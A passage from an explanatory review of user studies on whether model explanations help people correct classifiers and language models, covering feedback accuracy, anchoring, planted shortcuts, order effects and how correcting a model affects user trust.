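| Classifier | Accuracy before feedback | After label feedback | After word feedback | Difference between people with and without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (16 messages) | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% | Under 0.2 points |
| Strong (200 messages) | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% | Under 0.2 points |

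Feedback improved the weak classifier a lot, and feedback on words helped more than labels. Seeing the model's reasons added almost nothing to either kind of feedback. The paper gives no significance test for this added benefit (last column), but the results allow a rough estimate. For word feedback on the weak classifier, the standard deviation between people was 2.7 points with 30 people per group, so seeing the reasons is unlikely to have added much more than 1.5 points. Word feedback itself added 9.7 points.

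The explanations did change which words people named. With the weak classifier, 28% of the words named by people who had seen the model's top three words were among those three, compared with 21% for people who had not seen them. With the strong classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%. This shift towards the model's own words may be one reason why the feedback was no better, since a model learns less from a word it already relies on than from one it has overlooked.

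This is the best evidence on the question for simple text classifiers, but the design left explanations few ways to help. The topic was easy, and people mislabeled only 1% of messages, so explanations could hardly have improved the labels. Participants could not choose which messages to work on. They also could not see how a correction changed the model, because the researchers applied the feedback only after the study ended. The test messages came from the same collection as the training messages, and the researchers had deleted the senders' addresses to stop the classifier from learning them. Like Bob's name, those addresses are the sort of shortcut that an explanation is meant to expose.

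### Effects on frustration and trust

Explanations had a much clearer effect on how people felt about the weak classifier. The table gives the share of people who agreed they would be frustrated if they had to use the program.

| Classifier | Explanation | No feedback | Labels | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Not shown | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| | Shown | 73% | 62% | 48% |
| Strong | Not shown | 7% | 20% | 20% |
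| | Shown | 23% | 27% | 10% |

With the weak classifier, explanations significantly increased frustration, and being able to give feedback significantly reduced it. Explanations also lowered trust, while feedback raised it. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected people to be frustrated by seeing mistakes they could not fix, but in their comments people mainly blamed the model's poor quality, which the highlighted words made obvious. Lower trust in a program that gets a quarter of messages wrong is reasonable, and arguably a benefit of the explanation.

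With the strong classifier, frustration did not differ significantly between groups. Trust depended on the combination of explanations and feedback, and people who had to name words without seeing the model's words trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues advise designers not to ask for detailed feedback without giving an explanation. The experiment supports this advice only indirectly, because the significant difference was with the group that had neither.

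Many participants also misunderstood when a model learns. Of the 60 people who gave no feedback on the weak classifier, 47% expected it to do better on the next set of messages, and 53% thought it would now correctly classify a particular message it had previously got wrong. Some believed that such programs improve simply by running.

### Explanations that led people to agree with the model

When the right label is hard to determine, an explanation could help people give better labels, or it could lead them to accept the model's mistakes. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature, such as age or occupation. It was trained through active learning, with people labelling the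 cases it was least certain about.

The 36 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, were split into three groups of 12. One group saw only the person's details and gave a label. Another also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right. The last group saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. In all three groups, the model learned only from the labels. Comparing the last two groups therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the explanation, although the group with the chart also had to rate the chart.

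Each participant labelled 20 cases for a model that started with two labelled examples, and 20 for a model that had already learned from about 200. The order varied, and the model retrained after every label.

| Model | What people saw | Model accuracy afterwards | Correct labels | Labels that agreed with the model | Workload (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Details only | 67.0% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 2.08 |
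| | Prediction | 64.2% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 2.71 |
| | Prediction and reasons | 64.0% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 3.00 |
| Late | Details only | 80.4% | 54.2% | 47.9% | 2.25 |
| | Prediction | 80.8% | 58.8% | 55.8% | 2.67 |
| | Prediction and reasons | 80.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 3.14 |

The models did not differ significantly between the groups. In the late stage, 20 more labels could hardly change a model that already had 200. Those labels were also not much more accurate than random guesses. The cases that were hardest for the model were hard for people too.

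Ghai and colleagues found that people who had done well in 20 practice trials gave better labels when they saw the model's reasons as well as its prediction than when they saw only the prediction. People who had done badly gave worse labels when they saw the reasons, and they more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. Psychologists call this tendency to be pulled towards a value one has just seen "anchoring". Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help the people who knew least about the task. They found no measurable harm to the model, but with 12 people per group they could have detected only a large effect.

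Explanations did help people judge when a model was ready. People who saw explanations trusted the early model less than the other groups did, and trusted the late model more than the early one. In the group that saw only predictions, trust fell from 3.83 out of 5 for the early model to 2.71 for the late one. People with no AI experience placed very high trust in the model when they saw neither its predictions nor its explanations, and explanations lowered that trust to a more appropriate level. But explanations also reduced satisfaction among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and increased the workload of people with AI experience.

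People also commented on a wider range of things when they saw explanations. Those who saw only predictions mostly wrote about the person's job. Those who saw the bar chart wrote 258 comments, 81 of which were about how much weight a feature should have, for example that being married counted for too much. Another 28 were about removing a feature, adding one, or reversing its effect, and often showed surprise at features like gender. Ten were about combinations of features, for example that hours of work matter less in farming. Nearly half of the comments contained nothing usable. The model did not learn from any of them, so the study shows that explanations change the feedback people give, but not that this feedback would have improved the model.

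Participants' ratings of the explanations might also be a useful signal. They rated the model's reasons significantly higher when its prediction was correct. Even when participants rejected a prediction, they tended to rate the reasons higher if the model was right, though this difference was only marginally significant. An algorithm could therefore give less weight to a label if the person rejected the prediction but found the reasons convincing.

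### Which kind of explanation helps experts?

Healthcare workers know things about patients that a dataset lacks, so explanations may be more useful to them than to crowd workers. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers, including nurses, paramedics and trainees, a model that predicted diabetes from the records of 768 women. It combined many decision trees and was 80% accurate. Participants had 15 minutes to improve it by changing its training data. They could exclude a feature such as blood pressure, set limits on a feature's values, or have the program correct problems such as outliers. The model then retrained, and participants saw its new accuracy.

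Each person saw one of three dashboards:

- **Data.** How the values of each feature were distributed, which values looked abnormal, and an overall score for the quality of the data.
- **Model.** The model's most important features and its main decision rules.
- **Both.** All of the above.

People who saw both kinds of explanation ended up with significantly more accurate models than either of the other groups, and 16 of these 18 people improved on the original model. This group also reported a significantly higher workload. The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the system or how much they trusted it.

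The paper reports that 59.25% of the people with the data dashboard improved the model, against 40% of those with the model dashboard. These percentages don't fit the reported group sizes of 25 for data and 27 for model, but they would fit if swapped, as 10 out of 25 and 16 out of 27. The difference was not significant anyway, so this result doesn't show which kind of explanation works better alone.

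In interviews, another 30 healthcare workers favoured the data dashboard overall. Sixteen found that explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. One nurse saw little value in the model's ranking of risk factors because nurses use their own training to judge those. Another participant saw the accuracy rise and the explanations change, but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher".

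Bhattacharya and colleagues had no group without explanations, so the experiment compares explanations with one another and can't show whether any of them is better than none. The accuracy figures are also too high, because participants could try as many changes as they liked, see the test accuracy after each one and keep the best version. Some changes will raise the score on a particular set of test patients by luck, and the researchers did not check the final models on patients who weren't used to choose them. They also excluded 22 of the original 92 participants for leaving questions or tasks unfinished, and the group with both dashboards ended up the smallest. If people who found the fuller display too demanding gave up more often, the results of those who remained would overstate how well it works.

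### A proposal for a fairer test

People may benefit from explanations mostly when a model has a fault that they would otherwise miss. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, proposed a standard collection of faulty text classifiers for measuring this. They describe four ways in which researchers had tested explanations as a debugging tool:

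- People say what is wrong with a model and whether they would trust it, with or without explanations.
- People choose between a sound model and a faulty one.
- People correct a faulty model, and researchers measure how much it improves.
- Researchers give some training examples wrong labels, and people try to find them.

The third measures feedback most directly, but it compares the model before and after the corrections. Unless some people work without explanations, this comparison can't separate the value of the explanations from the value of the corrections.

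Idahl and colleagues also argue that researchers had planted faults without much care. In one test, researchers planted a shortcut by inserting the word "text" at random places in positive film reviews and "video" in negative ones, which produced sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". Anyone who reads a few such reviews will notice the problem without an explanation, so a comparison using this fault would underestimate how much explanations can help. A planted fault should be one that could occur naturally and is strong enough for the model to learn.

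They suggest describing each fault with numbers. If *n* is the number of texts that contain the planted pattern, *n*ₘₐₓ the number of those texts with the most common label among them, and *N* the size of the whole dataset, then

productivity = *n*ₘₐₓ / *n*  and  coverage = *n* / *N*

Productivity measures how well a pattern predicts a label, and coverage measures how often the pattern can be used. In one example, every negative review containing the word "movie" was deleted from a set of film reviews. The remaining reviews all read naturally, but "movie" now had a productivity of 1 because every review containing it was positive. A BERT classifier trained on this data got only 47.5% of the test reviews containing "movie" right, no better than guessing.

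This fault affected fewer than 3.3% of reviews, which makes it hard to find. If 3.3% of reviews contain "movie", someone reading the explanations of ten reviews picked at random has a 1 − 0.967¹⁰, or about 28%, chance of seeing at least one that does. It takes about 90 reviews to reach 95%. Many studies avoid this problem by showing people only faulty cases, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be to someone who doesn't know where to look. Participants in the 2011 email study also got stuck most often on where to look.

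Idahl and colleagues proposed a benchmark to measure whether people find faults and how fast, but did not build it. A test of feedback would also need to have people with and without explanations correct the same faulty models, then test the corrected models on data without the fault.

### Recent studies with language models

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 isolate what explanations add to people's feedback, and the closest ones with large language models each lack part of the comparison needed to do so.

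People now often correct a language model by rewriting its instructions instead of labelling examples. He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, studied this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 20 people, nearly all of them graduate students. Participants wrote instructions for rating the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale. They looked at the model's ratings, revised the instructions and tried again, at least four times, with no correct answers to check against. The researchers separately varied whether people saw the model's explanation of each rating and whether they reviewed 10 or 50 tweets per round.

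Only 9 of the 20 participants improved the model's accuracy. Every participant gave the same kind of feedback, so this design is the closest to that of Smith-Renner and colleagues. But the study compared only ten people who saw explanations with ten who didn't, so it could have detected only a very large effect. The accuracy measure also had a weakness, because it was agreement with labels that each participant gave at the end of the session. If explanations had persuaded someone to agree with the model's label for a tweet, the model would have scored higher without having learned anything.

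*Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, compared nine forms of help for raters checking facts in AI-written sentences. Each form went to a separate group of about 72 people. On the cases where the assisting model was unsure, only one form significantly improved raters' accuracy. It showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the model's reasoning or verdict.

| What raters saw | All cases | Cases the model got right | Cases the model got wrong |
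|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but they then also followed it when it was wrong, which cancelled the gain. Ghai and colleagues' participants who knew little about the task had the same problem. It seems to matter whether an explanation gives people material to check or a conclusion to accept.

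In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, their accuracy without help on the whole set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Even the evidence (search results and quotations) no longer made a significant difference on the unsure cases, and showing the full reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score made people do significantly worse. A single session with beginners may therefore overstate how much explanations help people who give feedback regularly.

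The researchers measured the accuracy of the raters' labels but did not train a model on them. More accurate labels should produce a better model, but beginners gained four points and the gain disappeared with practice, so the difference might not be noticeable.

Telling people what a model can do might also change their feedback. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), showing people one video about an agent before they compared examples of its behaviour significantly changed their preferences. For example, someone who doesn't know that a vehicle can only turn in a wide circle may prefer a clip with a sharp turn that the vehicle could never make. The paper finds that training works better when people's beliefs about an agent's abilities are accurate, and recommends telling them about its known limitations. However, the study with people was a proof of concept,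 and a change in preferences does not by itself show that the feedback became more useful.

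## What can go wrong when people correct a model through its explanations?

A correction can make a model worse without the person noticing. Alice might delete a word that her mail program needs to classify a hundred other messages, or accept a wrong reason because the program has been right all morning. The fault she ought to correct may never appear in an explanation. Correcting also takes effort, which may change her opinion of the program even if the program stays the same.

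### Fixing one case and breaking others

A word in an explanation can look like a mistake and still help the model. Qu, Arguello and Wang give an example from product reviews, where the word "problems" predicts a positive review, probably because many satisfied customers write "no problems".

Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. The weights are 0.8 for "problems", 1.0 for "great", −0.3 for "slow", −0.4 for "noisy", −1.5 for "broke" and zero for every other word. A shop has 100 reviews that contain "problems". All the numbers here are invented.

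| Review | Right answer | Number of such reviews | Score | Score without "problems" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Problems from day one, slow and noisy" | Negative | 10 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| "Slow delivery, no problems since" | Positive | 40 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| "Great, no problems" | Positive | 40 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| "Problems, then it broke" | Negative | 10 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

A user opens a review of the first kind, which the classifier has wrongly called positive. The explanation lists "problems" as the main reason, so she deletes the word from the classifier, and the review is now classified correctly. Across all 100 reviews, her deletion corrects 10 errors and introduces 40, so accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Retraining might recover some of the loss if other words can replace "problems" as evidence. An undo button like EluciDebug's would help only if she found out about the new errors.

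In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether such edits help on average. They recruited 25 researchers and students who knew some machine learning and gave each a classifier that combined many decision trees. The classifier was trained on 400 film reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. Participants decided whether to keep or delete each of the 56 most informative features. For each one, they saw ten review snippets containing it and the classifier's F1 on 100 other reviews, with and without it. The classifier retrained after every deletion.

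Participants deleted about half of the 56. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews used to calculate the scores they saw, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews that were not used in the editing. That fall is not statistically significant, so the edits may not have done harm, but they brought no overall improvement. Wu and colleagues could not work out what distinguished the people whose models did improve.

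The score on the screen was unreliable. Keeping or deleting a single word changed it by four or five points on average. One word in 6,460 is unlikely to matter that much, so most of these changes were probably chance, and anyone who acted on them was fitting the classifier to 100 particular reviews. The healthcare workers who improved a diabetes model could also watch its test accuracy.

Participants did not rely on the score much, though. In a separate experiment with 100 Mechanical Turk workers and made-up scores, how positive or negative a word sounded influenced people's decisions about three times as strongly as the score did. The practitioners behaved almost identically. Judging a word by how it sounds is what causes the error with "problems".

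To see whether a better strategy would help, Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations. Some simulated users went by the sound of a word, some by the score, and some by a mixture based on the real participants. They deleted words, replaced them with longer phrases, or worked through the misclassified texts one at a time. None of these approaches reliably improved the classifiers. Editing helped slightly with 500 labelled examples, made no difference with 1,000 and made the classifiers worse with 5,000. This fits the EluciDebug experiment, where word feedback was most useful to people with few labels.

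Two things limit what this study shows. Participants never saw why the classifier had made a particular prediction, so the study tests word deletion more than correction through explanations. The test reviews also came from the same collection as the training reviews, and deleting a shortcut doesn't help on data that contain the same shortcut. Workers in Ribeiro's study, who deleted words like "Posting" from a newsgroup classifier, did improve it on web pages from elsewhere. An edit seems to help when the person making it knows something that the data don't contain, which is rare for sentiment in film reviews.

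Wu and colleagues suggest showing people how a change affects the model as a whole before they make it. *Orbit* (2024), a tool for designing ranking systems with several goals, does this by showing individual examples alongside overall results. Wu and colleagues also suggest treating an edit as uncertain evidence that the data can outweigh. This would have protected the 40 reviews in the example, but it conflicts with the principle behind EluciDebug that a model should do what the user asks.

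### Does the order of the cases matter?

Programs that collect corrections usually choose which cases people see and in what order, and psychologists have long known that order can sway judgement. In 2021 Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw an AI system do well early on came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw early errors underrated it. But participants in that study chose which cases to look at and could not correct the system.

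Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested for order effects in a task that resembles explanatory interactive learning. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the face a classifier had detected. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide which boxes were wrong.

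In the first experiment, 359 people each checked the same 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were right overall. Only the timing of the errors varied.

| Share of correct boxes, first half to second half | Overlap between people's boxes and the face | Overlap with the model's box when it was wrong and the image was difficult | Rating of the model (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, 40% to 80% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 3.06 |
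| Constant, 60% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 3.11 |
| Falling, 80% to 40% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.13 |

People who saw many errors early were slightly less inclined to accept wrong boxes later, but only on difficult images, where the difference was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even someone who corrected every box perfectly would have scored about 0.13 on this measure, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face. The overlap between people's boxes and the face was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on difficult ones.

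The second experiment tested the effect of order with 354 people across two sessions of 40 images. The classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session. The researchers then told participants that it had been updated, and gave everyone the same second session. People's boxes overlapped the face by 0.78 in all three groups, and the groups agreed with the model about equally often and rated it similarly. The only significant difference was in how much worse people did on wrong boxes than on right ones. The gap was 16 points out of 100 for people who had seen the classifier improve, 15 for those who had seen no change and 13 for those who had seen it get worse.

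These effects are too small to matter for a task like this, and the experiments were large enough to detect moderate ones. But anyone can recognise a face, and people who can't judge a case for themselves have more reason to rely on the model, as the weaker participants did in the census experiment on explainable active learning. The researchers also didn't train a model on the corrected boxes, so any effect on a model has to be inferred from the quality of the feedback. Shuffling the cases within a session is still an easy precaution, since a program can do it. Pesenti and colleagues also suspect that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed, which would be a good reason to tell them.

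### Shortcuts that an explanation does not show

People can't reject a reason they don't notice. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and the question is whether explanations could alert her.

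The researchers planted one of three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the associated class, and as sound if the figure was below 10%. They then compared feature attribution with concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept such as "hospital tag", and training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

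Attribution maps of the faulty models highlighted the tag and the stripes on images that contained them, but did not reliably indicate the blur, which has no clear outline. An engineer who looked at images without the tag would learn little, because there was no tag to highlight.

The maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers added a tag to images for a model that didn't rely on tags, its maps still partly highlighted the tag. The similarity between these maps and a map of the tag alone ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. An engineer might therefore try to correct a fault that the model doesn't have.

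Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives median answers for the faulty classifier.

| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
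| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people hesitate, but no group rejected the classifier without a warning. When warned, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it. Someone has to name a concept before it can be scored, so this method can only confirm problems that people already suspect.

The result is consistent with the successes with sugar beet and newsgroup messages, where people could recognize the shortcuts. The plant scientists were already suspicious of 99% accuracy, and their network relied on a visible area of gel. In the newsgroup messages, a reader can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

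Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can extract. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple images. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model behind it was faulty, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen. On pictures of shapes such as hearts and ovals, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples (guessing would give 50%). It was right 84% to 90% of the time even with maps of images from the affected class that did not contain the shortcut.

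Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps differed. On images without the tag, maps from faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods, which is mostly weak by their rule of thumb. But a person with a single model has nothing to compare its maps with. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier doesn't solve the engineer's problem either, because it had 140 models to learn from, half of them with the shortcut it was meant to detect.

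The engineer can learn more by testing the model than by looking at more heat maps. If she suspects that the model relies on a particular feature, she can change that feature in the input and see whether the prediction changes, as the researchers did when they hid the opponent in Pong. If she suspects nothing, she can test the model on data from another source. The newsgroup classifier's poor accuracy on web pages would have revealed a fault, though not which one.

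### What correcting a model does to the person

People often say they want to correct the systems they use, but Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that doing so lowered their trust, in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes around the faces that a program had supposedly found. Half the participants only said whether each result was right. The others also removed wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from this between rounds. In reality the researchers had chosen every result beforehand, so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

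People who corrected the program's boxes thought it was less accurate and trusted it less, even when it improved. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 4% to 5% of the variation between people. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors more because they have to repair them, while a correct result takes only a click.

The two groups differed in more than the work they did, since only the correctors believed the program was learning. The three researchers separated these factors in the first experiment of *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, which had 107 participants. Believing the program was learning made no difference, but people who corrected boxes were significantly more likely to think it had got worse over time. The paper's summary also reports lower trust and perceived accuracy. Neither difference was significant in this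 experiment, though the difference in perceived accuracy came very close (p = 0.050). Two of the four groups reused participants from 2020, so this is not an independent confirmation.

The other two experiments used the textbook passages, one with 144 Mechanical Turk workers and the other with 94 students who saw the passages in varying order. In both, the kind of feedback, including changing the program's list of words, had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, trust or how relevant people found the program's words.

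The researchers' explanation is that a face is either inside a box or not, so moving the box feels like fixing a faulty program's mistake. They think changing the five words chosen to identify a topic feels more like teaching the program one's own view, because the choice is partly a matter of opinion. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The tasks also differed in material and length, and only the text program gave anything like reasons, as the researchers acknowledge. The explanation also fits poorly with an earlier study, in which people who could correct a weak email classifier were less frustrated with it even though almost every message had an obvious right label.

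A film recommender produced the most favourable result. In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload Through Interactive Process*, Kim, Koh and colleagues (2020) let 12 people adjust the weights of the features behind a recommendation, such as genre or director, while another 12 could only like or dislike the recommendations. The first group scored higher on a combined measure of understanding and satisfaction, and their score rose more over time. They also reported less effort, while the other group reported more.

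The measure says little about understanding, however. After each round, people judged ten explanations as correct or incorrect and gave their confidence from 1 to 9. The researchers added these up, counting "incorrect" as negative, to get a total *x* between −90 and 90, and calculated

score = number of likes × 1 / (1 + e^(−90*x*))

If they used the formula as printed, the fraction is practically 1 for any total above zero and practically 0 for any total below it, so the score is the number of films a person liked, provided they agreed with the explanations on balance. Agreeing with an explanation is also different from being able to predict what the recommender will do, which is the ability Kulesza and colleagues used to test mental models. And because this recommender did use the corrections, people may have been happier because they got better films. Honeycutt and colleagues kept their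 programs fixed to rule this out.

Lower trust matters if it stops people from using a program that works. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators who distrusted automatic alarms switched them off, and accidents increased. Among their own participants who corrected boxes, those who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the program used their corrections properly than those who saw it stay the same, but they did not trust it significantly more. Showing people that a program has improved may therefore not be enough to restore the trust they lost while correcting its mistakes.
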